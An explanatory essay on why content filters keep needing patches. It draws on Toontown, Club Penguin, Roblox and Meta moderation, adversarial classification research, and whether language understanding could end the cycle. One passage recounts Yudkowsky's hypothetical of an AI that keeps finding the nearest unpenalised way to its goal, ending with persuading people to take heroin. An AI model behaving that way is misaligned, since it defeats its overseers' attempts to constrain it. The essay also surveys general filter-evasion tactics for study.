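# Content filters, adversarial users and language understanding: why filters keep needing patches, and whether better understanding could end the need

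## What content filters do and how people get round them

A content filter is a program that decides whether a game displays a line of chat, a social network publishes a post, or a chatbot answers a request. It enforces a policy, which defines the forbidden messages. Online services depend on filters because their users write far more than human moderators can read. Ofcom's *Use of AI in Online Content Moderation* (2019), which the British communications regulator commissioned from Cambridge Consultants, already treated purely human review as impossible at the scale of the large platforms. Some users reword forbidden messages until they get through. The operator then fixes the filter, and the users reword their messages again.

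In 1996 Disney was considering HercWorld, an online world tied to its film *Hercules*, and asked a small company called Electric Communities what it would take to make it safe for children. Randy Farmer, one of the company's founders, recounts in Habitat Chronicles' *The Untold History of Toontown's SpeedChat* (2007) that he asked Disney what standard a message would have to meet. Disney answered that no child would be harassed, "even if they don't know they are being harassed". Farmer and his partners replied that HercWorld could not have chat, since no affordable amount of moderation could meet that standard.

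Someone from Disney then suggested a sentence builder, with menus that offered only safe words. Disney's project manager objected, having come from Knowledge Adventure, a children's software company that had tried the idea in a product called KA-Worlds. Its developers had spent several weeks building menus from ordinary grammar and harmless nouns such as animals and cars. When they had a 14-year-old boy try the builder, he took only minutes to write a sentence about a long-necked giraffe and a fluffy white bunny that was obviously obscene but contained no objectionable words. Knowledge Adventure gave up on the builder. This account is secondhand, based on Farmer's memory of a remark in a meeting, but the next part of the story is better documented.

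Toontown Online, which Disney launched in June 2003 for children aged seven and up, let strangers talk only by picking complete sentences from a menu called SpeedChat. To type freely to each other, two players needed a password, which one had to give the other outside the game, for instance by telephone. Mine, Shochet and Hughston (2003), who designed the game, wrote in *Building a Massively Multiplayer Game for the Million* that there was "no way to swap passwords in game". Each password worked once and expired after 48 hours. In *Postmortem*, Goslin (2004) gave the reasoning of the team he led, which was that nobody could use SpeedChat to pass on personal information because it had a finite set of sentences.

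The reasoning was wrong. Two distinguishable signals are enough to spell out any message in an agreed code, and Toontown soon had many more. Disney gave players houses and furniture, and players who had never met arranged the furniture into letters and numbers to spell out the password one character at a time. They used SpeedChat only for friendly agreement. Schneier (2007), in *Ubiquity of Communication*, noted other methods that used gestures and the canned sentences, and Techdirt's *Creating Family Friendly Chat More Difficult Than Imagined (1996)* found a page of them on a wiki at one of Disney's own web addresses. Farmer concluded that "customers will always find a way to connect with each other". He had warned Disney about this problem in 1996, when a HercWorld designer proposed letting children push building blocks around.

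Disney's idea of a password that only real acquaintances could share is still in use. Roblox, a game platform with well over a hundred million daily users, many of them children, announced in *Revolutionizing Digital Connection* (2025) that teenagers could skip the usual filters when chatting with people they know in real life. They use a QR code or a phone contact list to prove the acquaintance. Roblox still monitors these chats for grooming, so it relies less on the code than Disney did.

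The Toontown story raises two questions. The first is whether the fixes ever end. Even if Disney had stopped players from moving furniture, they could still have communicated with gestures. The second is whether a filter that understood what players were doing would have needed the fixes at all. SpeedChat had no such understanding, but an adult in the room would probably have noticed players arranging picture frames into a 4 on the wall, just as the adults at Knowledge Adventure understood at once what the giraffe meant.

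Toontown also had a problem with the names that players invented for their characters, which Disney filtered for obscenity. Goslin admitted that his team had underestimated the players' ingenuity. The team refined the filter and built up a very long list of bad words and euphemisms, but in the end it saw only two options, abolishing invented names or having a person read every one, and it chose the second. Disney's experience shows the patch cycle from start to finish. The patch cycle is the sequence of evasion, patch and new evasion. An adversary is anyone who tries to get a forbidden message past a filter, whether a predator or a bored teenager. Evasion is rewording, disguising or splitting up the message so that the filter passes it, and a patch is a change that the operator makes to the filter after seeing a particular evasion.

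This case supports both sides of the later argument. A reader who understood the names solved the problem where patching had not. But a name is only a few words long and its owner can wait for approval, which is hardly true of live chat.

### Four kinds of filter

The oldest kind of content filter is the block list, which stops any message containing a forbidden word or pattern. Block lists are fast and need little computing power, but they ignore context. In April 1996, the internet provider AOL's profanity filter prevented people in the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts because the town's name contains an obscene word.

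An allow list blocks everything except what is on it. SpeedChat used one made of sentences, and the KA-Worlds builder used one made of words. The method suits places where people need to say very little, since it blocks almost everything anyone might want to say.

A trained classifier is a statistical model. People label thousands of messages as permitted or forbidden under the policy, and the model learns what the forbidden ones have in common. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out, such a classifier "never actually sees the safety policy"; it has to infer the rule from the labels. It can catch a phrase that nobody thought to list, provided the phrase resembles one in the labelled messages.

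The newest kind of filter is a language model, the technology behind AI chatbots. The operator asks it to judge a message, often giving it the written policy to apply. The model can weigh context and explain its decision, but it is slow and expensive to run. In some product launches, OpenAI has used as much as 16% of its total computing for such safety reasoning. It also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples could still outperform its policy-reading model.

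Large services mix these methods. Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026) describes rules that the company can change within minutes, small specialised models that read chat as users type it, and a new third layer of very large models that handle the cases the small ones are unsure about. The large models cannot keep up with live chat on their own, and their errors tend to block innocent messages. With all three layers in place, Roblox let through one-twentieth as many messages that shared or asked for personal information. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is moving the same way. Its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that its newer systems can follow shifting code words, slang and the changing meanings of emoji. By the middle of 2026, language models had replaced half of all requests for human review at Meta, according to a Financial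 Times report summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). People can therefore now test on working systems whether better understanding ends the need for patches.

### Kinds of evasion

An evasion must pass the filter and still make sense to its intended reader, who may be a person or a machine. Most methods fall into five broad kinds.

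Altered spelling disguises a forbidden word but leaves it recognisable, through misspelling, odd spacing or symbols that look like letters. Code words replace it with an agreed substitute. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026), a study of harmful teenage videos on the Chinese platforms Douyin and Kwai, found 13 types of such jargon in 1,755 videos and described them as stable euphemisms that the community recognised. Because these terms are stable and widely known, moderators can learn them too.

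Innuendo is harder to patch, because each word has its ordinary meaning and only the combination suggests the forbidden meaning. Banning the word "giraffe" would not have solved Knowledge Adventure's problem. Splitting spreads a message over several lines or turns, none of which breaks the policy alone. Encoding expresses the message in another system of signs, such as a cipher or, in Toontown, furniture, and the intended reader needs to know the key.

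*An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (Kaushik, Hasan and two colleagues, 2026) documents several of these methods in use. The researchers recorded public chat in four popular games during 2024 and 2025 and extracted about two million messages from 105,000 users. Roblox had masked part of 88,273 of those messages, roughly 4%. The researchers then read 12,612 messages from 94 users whom the filter had caught repeatedly, to see what they did next. Many rephrased and tried again, most commonly by splitting. Some probed the filter, sending one variant after another to find out what it let through. Roblox's row of hash marks helped them by showing at once which words had failed. Because these 94 users were selected as persistent offenders, their chat is good evidence of how determined users behave, but not of how many there are. The recordings also predate the third layer that Roblox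 announced in March 2026.

For *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome*, a study of abuse among fans of otome games (romance games made mainly for women), Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) collected 620,045 posts about games from the Chinese network Weibo and the American site Reddit. Of the distinct abusive expressions their software identified, 39.89% on Weibo and 22.77% on Reddit used slang, abbreviation or substitution. Fans also abbreviate out of habit, so not all of these expressions were meant to evade filters. The researchers also excluded posts marked as deleted or removed, so disguised abuse is probably overrepresented in their sample, which consisted mostly of posts that had survived moderation.

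### Misses, false alarms and the price of a stricter filter

A filter's miss rate is the share of forbidden messages it passes, and its false alarm rate is the share of permitted messages it blocks. Suppose users send 1,000,000 messages, of which 5,000 are forbidden, and the filter catches 95% of the forbidden ones and blocks 1% of the rest.

| | Blocked | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 forbidden messages | 4,750 | 250 |
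| 995,000 permitted messages | 9,950 | 985,050 |

A filter that misses only 5% of forbidden messages and wrongly blocks only 1% of permitted ones can still be wrong about most of what it blocks. If permitted messages outnumber forbidden ones by 199 to 1, the filter blocks 14,700 of every million messages, and about two-thirds of those are innocent, because 1% of the permitted messages is more than 95% of the forbidden ones. Real filters can have the same problem. Kaushik and Hasan tested an open language model on 2,000 hand-labelled stretches of Roblox chat. The model found 71% of the unsafe ones, but only 31% of those it flagged were unsafe.

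Precision, the share of blocked messages that deserved blocking, is 32% in the example. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put the company's precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. To reach 90% while catching the same 4,750 forbidden messages, the filter in the example could wrongly block only about 530 permitted ones, a false alarm rate of roughly 0.05%. However, precision does not count the forbidden messages a filter misses, so a filter that stopped only the 50 most blatant could score 100% while letting the other 4,950 through.

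A classifier typically gives each message a score and blocks those above a threshold, which operators can usually lower to make the filter stricter. A lower threshold catches some of the 250 missed messages, but it also blocks permitted messages that resemble them, such as a child repeating an insult to report it. If the stricter setting halved the misses to 125 and doubled the false alarm rate to 2%, the filter would wrongly block 19,900 messages. That is 9,950 more than before, or about 80 for each additional forbidden message caught.

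Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the opposite choice in January 2025. He announced that Meta's filters would need much higher confidence before removing anything and conceded that "we're going to catch less bad stuff", as quoted in Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid*. At first, the amount of violating content stayed largely unchanged in most problem areas, while enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by half, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). By the third quarter, nudity and graphic violence had risen on both Facebook and Instagram, and bullying had risen on Facebook, though Meta attributed this largely to changes in how it trained reviewers and ran its reviews.

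The trade-off between missing violating content and blocking innocent content depends on how good the filter is, and a better filter can reduce both errors. In early tests, Meta's system for detecting adult sexual solicitation caught more than twice as much violating content as its human reviewers had, and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Adding a code word to a block list seldom reduces both errors. The new entry blocks adversaries who use the word, but also everyone who uses it innocently. Once the adversaries switch to another word, the entry blocks only innocent users.

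## The argument that patching never ends

The case for an endless patch cycle has four premises.

1. A filter detects signs of forbidden meaning, such as words and patterns, and not the meaning itself.
2. People can express the same meaning in other signs at little cost.
3. The adversary sees the filter's verdict and moves after it.
4. Patches have to be narrow, because broad ones block ordinary speech.

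Suppose all four premises are true. Then some wording will always express the forbidden meaning and pass the filter, an adversary who watches the filter's verdicts will find it, and the operator's patch will block that wording but not similar ones. The adversary then uses one of those, and the cycle repeats. The argument does not assume that the operator is careless or the software old, but each premise faces a serious objection.

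### Signs and meanings

In *Custodians of the Internet* (2018), the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie described automatic detection as an attempt to draw "a meaningful distinction without understanding meaning". A detector measures a proxy, something countable that tends to accompany what the operator wants to find. For example, software for finding pornography looks for large unbroken areas of skin-coloured pixels, and it kept flagging sunsets by mistake. Even a perfect version would find nudity, which is not the same as pornography. Twitter's engineers noticed that the harassment users reported often resembled spam, with rapid repeated messages from new accounts that had few followers. They could detect that pattern, but harassment took many other forms, and Gillespie suspects that this partial success gave the company false comfort.

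He was writing before language models could apply a written policy, and their ability to do so is the obvious objection to this premise. A model can recognise an insult that contains no rude word. In a talk published as Iyer's *Transcript* (2024), Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, calls human beings "bad at content moderation" and argues that language models could improve on current practice. Platforms are acting on similar hopes. TikTok announced in August 2025 that it would lay off moderators in favour of AI systems, as Bernard (2025) reports in *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*.

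A defender of the premise can fall back on a weaker version, in which the filter may understand a great deal but sometimes gives the wrong verdict, and the adversary can find out where. Suppose only 1 in 100 rewordings of a forbidden message gets through, and attempts are independent. Someone who tries 100 rewordings then has a 63% chance of at least one success. If better understanding cuts the rate to 1 in 10,000, the same chance requires 10,000 attempts. The weaker premise is much harder to refute, but it proves less, since few people will make 10,000 attempts to send a rude message in a game.

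Huang (2024) argues in *Content Moderation by LLM* that accuracy is the wrong standard for language models. He would instead use them to separate easy cases from hard ones, explain decisions and give human reviewers more context. This division of labour assumes that some hard cases will remain.

### The price of rewording

If each letter of a blocked six-letter word can be written four ways, as itself or as one of three characters that look like it, the word has 4⁶ = 4,096 spellings. Blocking the plain spelling leaves 4,095 others that people can still read. An operator who blocks each one only after seeing it could have to add thousands of entries for a single word.

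No competent operator would list all 4,096 spellings separately. A normalising rule converts every look-alike character back to its letter before the filter checks the text against its list, so one entry covers them all. This is a good objection to the second premise, because it shows that evasions come in families and that one patch can remove a whole family. If there are only a few families, operators might be able to finish patching them.

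The adversary can then switch to synonyms. Normalising the text does not catch these, because they contain no disguised letters. The operator can list the synonyms too, since a dictionary holds a limited number, but the adversary can then invent code words. Any word can become a code word if the people using it agree, so the supply of rewordings does not run out.

Rewording has drawbacks that respelling doesn't, though. Anyone can read a respelled word, but a synonym may be weaker or vaguer than the original, and somebody has to teach readers a new code word before it means anything to them. Gillespie describes the worst material on Facebook as "meant to evade judgment while still having impact", and the need for impact limits how far people can disguise it, so rewording, though easy at first, may become harder.

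### Who moves last

In August 2020 Facebook restricted groups devoted to QAnon, an American conspiracy theory. Administrators of QAnon pages began respelling the movement's name almost immediately, according to The Markup's *Targeting Trump Fans, QAnon Ad Slips Through Facebook's Filters* (2020). Earlier, Facebook had published details of Rosetta, a tool that extracts the words from images so that software can check them. QAnon followers responded by making images with distorted lettering, according to WIRED's *QAnon Is Trying to Trick Facebook's Meme-Reading AI*. It is unclear whether the distortions worked. Carl Vondrick, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told the magazine that the usual remedy was to add the new examples to the training data and train again. He said this takes anything from minutes to weeks and would probably start an arms race.

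An operator could respond by hiding the verdict. A service can accept a message but show it to nobody, delay its decision, or close the account after a few failures. Roblox, for example, could have chosen not to display the hash marks that revealed its filter's decisions. Secrecy slows the adversary down, but it can't last indefinitely, because the adversary wants a reply from the intended reader and can learn from not getting one. It also has a drawback for the operator. Gillespie told WIRED that designers can learn from attacks where a system's limits are and how to strengthen it, so a filter that nobody has tested may fail when it matters most.

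The claim that the adversary moves last is also somewhat arbitrary. Operators respond too, so which side appears to move last depends on when the observer stops watching. The argument requires the adversary to respond faster, or with fewer resources, than the operator. In the QAnon case that was true for about two months, until Facebook replaced its restrictions on the groups with an outright ban on QAnon content in October.

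### A thousand words a day

Club Penguin, an online world for children that Disney bought in 2007, is an example of narrow patching. Its co-founder Lane Merrifield told GamesIndustry.biz's *MMO Week* in 2008 that "we're adding 500 to 1000 words every day to the filters". The game designer Raph Koster used the upper figure in his headline, *Club Penguin adds 1000 words a day to their filter*, and that figure became the better-known one. Even at 1000 words a day, listing every spelling of the six-letter word above would take four days.

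A year of such additions would total 180,000 to 365,000 entries, as many as a large dictionary holds. One of Koster's readers suggested that most were variant spellings typed by children trying to beat the filter. Merrifield attributed them instead to the slang that kept entering the language. Later that year he told a conference that the company was "adding and removing several hundred words a day" (Carless, 2008). He gave "lollipop" as an example of a word whose meaning a new pop song had changed overnight.

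Removing words from a filter's list matters as much as adding them. A permanent ban on "lollipop" would stop children talking about sweets long after they had forgotten the song. Lists also go wrong across languages, because a string that is obscene in one may be harmless in another. Engadget's *MMO Family* (2012) raised this problem along with the Scunthorpe problem. The Spokesman-Review reported in 2007 that some children had split a rude word between the two ends of a sentence, and that Club Penguin's filter now blocked this. Such a patch can also block harmless messages, because a filter that joins distant pieces of a sentence will sometimes form a rude word that no child intended.

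Club Penguin later adopted a broader method that seems to have avoided the trade-off. It tagged every word and phrase, for example as a noun, a verb, a location or a pet, and then approved or refused combinations of tags. According to ITPro's *Club Penguin*, the company believed that children could now express themselves more freely and safely. It gave no error rates, but a broad rule need not block ordinary speech if it targets something that ordinary speech lacks.

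The fourth premise therefore holds only where the filter has no such feature. After the song came out, two children could type the same sentence about a lollipop and mean different things, and no rule about combinations of words could have told the two meanings apart. The premise also matters less to an operator who can tolerate false alarms. Operators of children's games often can, but an email provider is in serious trouble if it loses a job offer.

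### Adversarial classification as a game

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, turned this contest into mathematics. Their filter is a naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical model that gives each word a score:

score of a word = log (its frequency in forbidden messages ÷ its frequency in permitted messages)

Words typical of forbidden messages score above zero, and words typical of permitted ones score below it. The filter adds up the scores, adjusts for how common forbidden messages are, and blocks any message whose total exceeds a threshold. The threshold depends on how much worse the operator considers a false alarm than a miss.

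The adversary knows all the scores. A blocked message's score exceeds the threshold by some amount, called the gap. Each change to the message carries a penalty for the adversary, who looks for the set of changes that closes the gap with the smallest total penalty. If that total is less than the fixed gain from passing the filter, the adversary makes the changes. Otherwise, the adversary leaves the message alone.

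The operator then responds with a new filter that accounts for how the adversary chooses disguises. For each message, the filter finds the forbidden originals whose easiest disguise would be exactly this text and adds up their probabilities. A message that falls just short of the threshold now looks suspicious if an adversary could easily have produced it from a blocked one.

Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The adversary gained 20 units for each spam message that got through and lost 1 unit for every word added or replaced, so it could make up to 20 changes to a message without a net loss. The operator counted a false alarm as ten times as bad as a miss.

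| Filter | Attack | Spam missed, of 481 | Legitimate messages blocked, of 2,412 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary | Added innocent words | 481 | 2 |
| Adversary-aware | Added innocent words | 93 | 0 |
| Ordinary | Synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Adversary-aware | Synonyms | 164 | 1 |

Adding words defeated the ordinary filter completely, but a filter built to counter this attack undid all the damage with no false alarms. This counts against the view that every strong patch must block innocent people. Synonyms did more lasting harm, since even the filter built to counter them missed 70 more messages than the ordinary filter had missed before any attack.

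The experiment favored the operator, who knew exactly which changes the adversary could make and the penalty for each. The adversary also assumed that the filter had not adapted. A real operator rarely knows this much about an adversary who is still inventing new methods.

When the researchers let the two sides keep playing in the word-adding version, the contest never settled. The adversary padded spam with the most innocent-looking words, and the filter, retrained on the padded spam, stopped treating those words as innocent. The adversary then switched to other words, and returned to the first ones once they had disappeared from spam and looked innocent again. The filter's performance alternated between two levels. This is an endless patch cycle, but neither side gains a lasting advantage. It also depends on a simplification, because the adversary in these rounds always modelled the filter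 as naive Bayes. The researchers expected that real systems "will always require regular human intervention", because adversaries are resourceful and unpredictable.

### When the cycle stops

The adversary in this game gives up when disguising a message is more trouble than the message is worth. The four premises leave out this condition, which can end the cycle of patching even while ways to evade the filter remain.

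Suppose getting a certain insult past the filter is worth 20 units to a player. The units cover everything the player cares about, including time, effort and the force the insult loses when readers have to decode it. The player has four ways to evade the filter, and the operator patches each one after seeing it.

| Cheapest evasion still open | Cost | Net gain to the adversary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
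| Respelling | 2 | 18 | Adversary sends it, operator patches |
| Synonym | 6 | 14 | Adversary sends it, operator patches |
| New code word | 11 | 9 | Adversary sends it, operator patches |
| Cipher with a shared key | 25 | −5 | Adversary gives up |

The cycle ends after three patches. The operator hasn't blocked the cipher, but using it is too much trouble for an insult worth 20. If the message were worth 40, as it might be to a predator or a drug dealer, the cipher would yield a gain of 15 and the cycle would continue.

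The third patch in this example may be unrealistic, however, because it blocks code words as a class, which a block list cannot do. If the operator can ban only the particular code word in use, the adversary can spend 11 units inventing another, gain 9 again, and repeat this forever. Patches end the cycle by making the easiest remaining evasion harder, and any number of patches that don't do this will achieve nothing lasting.

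The effort per message can also fall. Two friends who use 25 units of effort to agree on a cipher and then exchange 50 messages have used half a unit per message. Toontown's players put up with the furniture code because a single password gave them unlimited conversation.

Operators also have a reason to stop changing a filter. Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, describe a filter that flags a computer as infected if it sends more than a certain number of emails a day. The attacker sends fewer emails to stay under the limit, but sending almost none would earn almost nothing. The operator would like to lower the limit further, but that would flag too many healthy machines. At some point neither side gains by changing anything, and what the paper calls a "seemingly never ending game" stops.

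The game may settle into a bad outcome, with infected machines still sending as much as the limit allows. An operator who cannot accept that has to change the game, either by measuring something new or by making evasion harder. The paper gives the example of a lender who makes lying harder by starting to check whether applicants really own their homes. A chat service might get the same effect if users had to spend months earning an account that it could quickly revoke.

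Gillespie expects the work to continue for a reason that has little to do with the adversary's resources. He argues that a classifier's training data can never include forms of abuse that appeared after the data was collected. People have to notice those forms before they can retrain the software, so the human labour moves elsewhere but doesn't end. He told WIRED that moderation may be "an ongoing effort that must evolve" as adversaries innovate and cultural values change. Club Penguin's experience with slang supports him, because "lollipop" would have needed attention even if no child had been trying to beat the filter. But that kind of upkeep is more like revising a dictionary than fighting an arms race, and the need for it is a much weaker conclusion than the one the four premises were meant to establish. In a later article, *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale*, Gillespie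 added that even if companies could automate moderation effectively, it is not clear that they should.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, described a similar cycle without a human adversary. In *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site for mathematics and AI safety, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps with the rubbish. As it grows more capable, it considers giving people heroin. The programmers penalise giving heroin, so it turns to cocaine. They penalise every prohibited drug, so it plans to research a new one. When they rule out forcing drugs on anyone by any means, it designs an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily.

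An AI settles on the action that best serves its goal, and its programmers add a penalty meant to exclude that action and everything like it. Once the AI has more options, its new best action is often the one that escapes the penalty while differing least from the old one. Yudkowsky expects this under three conditions. Something must be searching for ways to reach a goal. There must be too many options for anyone to list all those similar to a forbidden one, which rules out noughts and crosses, where a programmer can check every square. And the programmers must lack an exact definition of what they want.

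Content filters meet all three. Adversaries search for ways around them, language gives those adversaries a very rich space to search, and policies are vague about borderline cases. Anish Athalye, who studied attacks on AI at MIT, said in WIRED that with moderation systems "we don't even know what the specification is". Yudkowsky himself uses an example from human behaviour, noting that when a law bans a profitable practice, businesses often adopt the closest legal one.

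The motives are different, however. According to an earlier version of the entry, preserved in the revision history on the forum LessWrong, the AI has no secret wish for the forbidden thing and moves to the nearest alternative only because that now ranks highest. A person evading a filter wants precisely the forbidden meaning, so "nearest" describes human evasion even better than it describes the AI's. Yudkowsky's deeper remedy, trying to build an AI with better goals, is therefore unavailable, because a chat service cannot change what its users want.

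In other ways people are easier opponents. They get bored, they have to make themselves understood, and they can lose their accounts, whereas the AI in the story loses nothing by continuing to search. The AI also eventually becomes too capable for anyone to edit it against its will, so a failure at that stage is permanent. A company can always patch its filter later, and most companies can tolerate a few misses in the meantime.

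Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that nobody sensible would build a system to maximise something and then rule out bad results one by one, because the plan "looks totally doomed". Filter operators can't avoid this problem, because their customers do the searching for whatever the filter still allows. Arbital recommends confining an AI to approved categories of action instead of forbidding bad ones, which amounts to an allow list. Disney tried that with SpeedChat, but players used furniture to get around it.

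Yudkowsky's broader term for such difficulties is patch resistance. Arbital's *Patch resistance* defines a problem as patch-resistant if someone expects simple fixes to make it reappear elsewhere. He says this does not make the problem unsolvable. An earlier wording on LessWrong tied the label to the current state of the art, so a person could call a problem patch-resistant while believing a general solution exists but nobody yet knows how to build it.

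His historical example is a burglar alarm. A ringing alarm suggests a burglar, unless there has just been an earthquake, which could have set it off. Early AI researchers tried to capture this sort of reasoning in formal logic, but they kept needing new special rules because logic was the wrong tool. Causal models, which represent what causes what and how likely it is, later produced the right conclusions without special rules.

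A block list could be the wrong tool in the same sense. If so, the thousand daily additions at Club Penguin are evidence about word lists and not much about filtering in general, and a program that understood language would make them unnecessary. The comparison is weak in one respect, because users adapt their messages to get past a filter, while the burglars in the logicians' example were not adapting to the rules.

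## The argument that moderation requires human-level language understanding

Some people think that content filters would stop needing patches if they understood language, and that a filter this good would amount to human-level AI. Programmers call such problems AI-complete. According to the *AI-complete* entry in The Jargon File, a long-running glossary of programmers' slang, solving one presupposes building a machine with human-level intelligence, so the problem is "just too hard". One of the entry's examples is building a system that understands and speaks a language as well as a person does.

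In *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy credits Fanya Montalvo with proposing the term "AI-complete" in the 1980s. It is modeled on "NP-complete", a label for problems such as fitting a school's lessons into a timetable. Nobody knows a fast general method for any of these problems, but a fast method for one would give a fast method for all of them.

The link between such problems is reduction, which means converting every case of problem A into a case of problem B, so that anyone who can solve B can also solve A. For example, someone who can add, subtract, halve and square numbers can also multiply them, because

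x × y = ((x + y)² − x² − y²) ÷ 2

You can work out 7 × 5 by squaring their sum to get 144, subtracting their squares, 49 and 25, and halving the remaining 70. This reduces multiplication to squaring, so squaring is at least as hard as multiplication, apart from a few easy steps. People often get the direction backwards. Proving that moderation is as hard as general intelligence would require converting other problems into moderation problems. The fact that a human-level machine could moderate well doesn't prove it, since such a machine could also play noughts and crosses, which doesn't require human-level intelligence.

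Yampolskiy made the idea more precise by imagining a Human Oracle, a function that can give any answer human minds could give. A problem is AI-complete if the oracle can solve it and every other problem the oracle can solve can be converted into it quickly. He starts with the Turing test, in which a machine must answer a judge's questions as a person would. The judge can ask anything, so any problem can be put into the test as a question. Chess is not AI-complete, because a chess position can hold only a little information.

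People who describe content filtering as AI-complete often combine two claims. The necessity claim is that a filter must understand language as well as a person does to catch every rewording. The sufficiency claim is that a filter that understands language this well would catch every rewording. Either could be true without the other. Adversaries might have tricks that fool even careful human readers, or some simpler method might work as well as understanding.

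### Why a filter might need to understand

Suppose a children's game lets players say what they like about its characters but forbids them to insult each other. Ella is a player and the witch is a character. Consider two messages:

- Ella ran away from the witch because she is so smelly.
- Ella ran away from the witch because she is so cowardly.

The filter should pass the message about the smell, because "she" is the witch, and block the one about cowardice, because "she" is Ella. Banning both adjectives would stop players from making fun of the witch. A rule that "she" always means whoever the sentence named last would wrongly pass the message about cowardice. Counting words doesn't work either, because swapping Ella and the witch reverses both decisions without changing which words appear. The filter has to take into account that people run away from bad smells and that cowards run away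 from witches.

Terry Winograd used a similar pair of sentences in his 1972 thesis (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022, *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*). In one, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence; in the other, because "they" advocated it. Hector Levesque later proposed using such pairs to test whether machines understand language.

Judging other mild messages takes other kinds of understanding. "The room smells so much better since Ella left" implies that Ella smells but contains no insulting words. "Well saved, Ella" is praise after a good save and mockery after she has let in nine goals. "Sam called me smelly" repeats an insult to report it, and a filter that blocks it stops the victim from complaining.

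Judging some messages also requires factual knowledge. "Ella has as many friends as there are penguins at the North Pole" is an insult because no penguins live there. If the sentence said Antarctica instead, it would be a compliment. This is a small reduction of the kind that Yampolskiy's definition requires, because anyone could find out whether something existed by putting it in place of the penguins and seeing whether a perfect filter blocked the message. Yampolskiy quotes the same conclusion about language in general from a 1992 encyclopedia of AI: "Encyclopedic knowledge is required to understand natural language."

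But the reduction works only with a perfect filter, and no operator needs one. A child who doesn't know where penguins live won't notice the insult. A filter for a game played by eight-year-olds therefore needs roughly an eight-year-old's knowledge, which is much less than the Human Oracle's. The necessity claim also assumes that the operator cares about false alarms, since blocking everything requires no understanding.

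### The intended reader

The sufficiency claim rests on the premise that an evasion is useless unless its intended reader understands it. If Ella's friends can work out from the text that a message insults her, a filter that reads as well as they do can too, even if the wording is new. The operator therefore doesn't need to patch the filter for each new wording.

The programmer Paul Graham made this argument about email in *A Plan for Spam* (2002). Spammers had found ways around every other barrier, he wrote, but "they have to deliver their message, whatever it is", so they would have no way around software that could recognise it. He added that a person hired to throw out spam would have little trouble doing so.

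Graham didn't think the software had to understand the message, though. He spent about six months writing rules that looked for individual features of spam, but the last few percent were very hard to catch, and stricter rules blocked more legitimate mail. He then built a statistical filter that scored words in much the same way as naive Bayes, using about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones, and judged a new message by its fifteen most informative words. On his own mail, it missed fewer than 5 in every 1,000 spam messages and blocked nothing legitimate. If spammers replaced a letter in a rude word with a digit, the filter would automatically learn the new spelling and treat it as stronger evidence of spam than the old one.

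Graham accepted that a good reader could stop spam but denied that stopping it required anything like a human reader. Spam suits his view because most of it is sales pitches and most ordinary mail isn't. But the padding attack that Dalvi and colleagues simulated two years later completely defeated a similar filter. A person would still have noticed the sales pitch, but the filter missed it because it only counted words.

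Graham also expected filters to make spam less profitable. At best, 15 in every million recipients responded to spam, compared with 3,000 per million for a mail-order catalogue, and spam was profitable only because sending it cost almost nothing. If filters forced spammers to tone down their pitches, fewer people would respond and some spammers would give up. He thought the spam of the future might be one neutral line recommending a link. A friend could send the same line, so even a perfect reader couldn't tell from the words alone whether it was spam, which is a problem for the sufficiency claim.

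### What else the filter has to know

The intended-reader argument tacitly assumes that the filter shares the reader's knowledge as well as the reader's language. A stranger who reads "Ella has as many friends as there are coins in my pocket" learns nothing about Ella. A friend who has just watched the sender spend the last coin will recognise the insult because the friend knows the pocket is empty, not because the friend is better at English. Yampolskiy's Human Oracle might recognise it too, since it combines all human minds, including the friend's. A filter has no access to what the friend knows, and a private code exploits that gap.

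Even Dave Willner, the former OpenAI executive who favours moderation by language model, accepts this limit. In the talk that Iyer published, he says that calling someone an elephant could mean they are old, fat, wise or Republican. He says that nobody outside the relationship can know which, and that "there never will be" a way to find out.

Graham's filter partly met the condition because he had trained it on his own mail. The word "Lisp", the name of a programming language, worked almost like a password for his inbox because it appeared in many of his legitimate messages and none of his spam. A filter trained on strangers' mail would have lacked this clue. When the intended reader is a chatbot, the filter has to interpret messages as well as the chatbot does, and a much weaker filter may be unable to.

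A filter must also act on what it has understood. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) examined how AI moderation systems treat reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without hostility. It found that even systems that recognised this use with reasonable average accuracy tended to treat it as hateful. Better language understanding alone would not correct those errors.

### Cunningham's forecast

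In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that hate speech was hard to detect because it was "very linguistically nuanced". He was optimistic that AI tools could handle some of the nuances within five to ten years, according to the Washington Examiner's *Mark Zuckerberg*. The Next Web's *Codifying humanity* (2021), a response to a new Meta system that engineers could retrain quickly, argued that AI would remain bad at moderation "until it achieves human-level performance in language and social understanding". It added that success might require artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do anything a person can. This is a version of the necessity claim, so it doesn't imply that human-level AI would succeed. "Social understanding" also covers much more than language.

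The economist Tom Cunningham gave a more detailed forecast in a 2023 essay. He distinguished a message's internal properties, which depend only on its content, from its external properties, which depend on facts outside it. He classed whether a picture shows nudity and whether a text contains hate speech as internal, and whether a headline is true and who sent a message as external. Cambridge Consultants had made a similar distinction in 2019 between harmful content that moderators can identify from the content alone and content that requires context.

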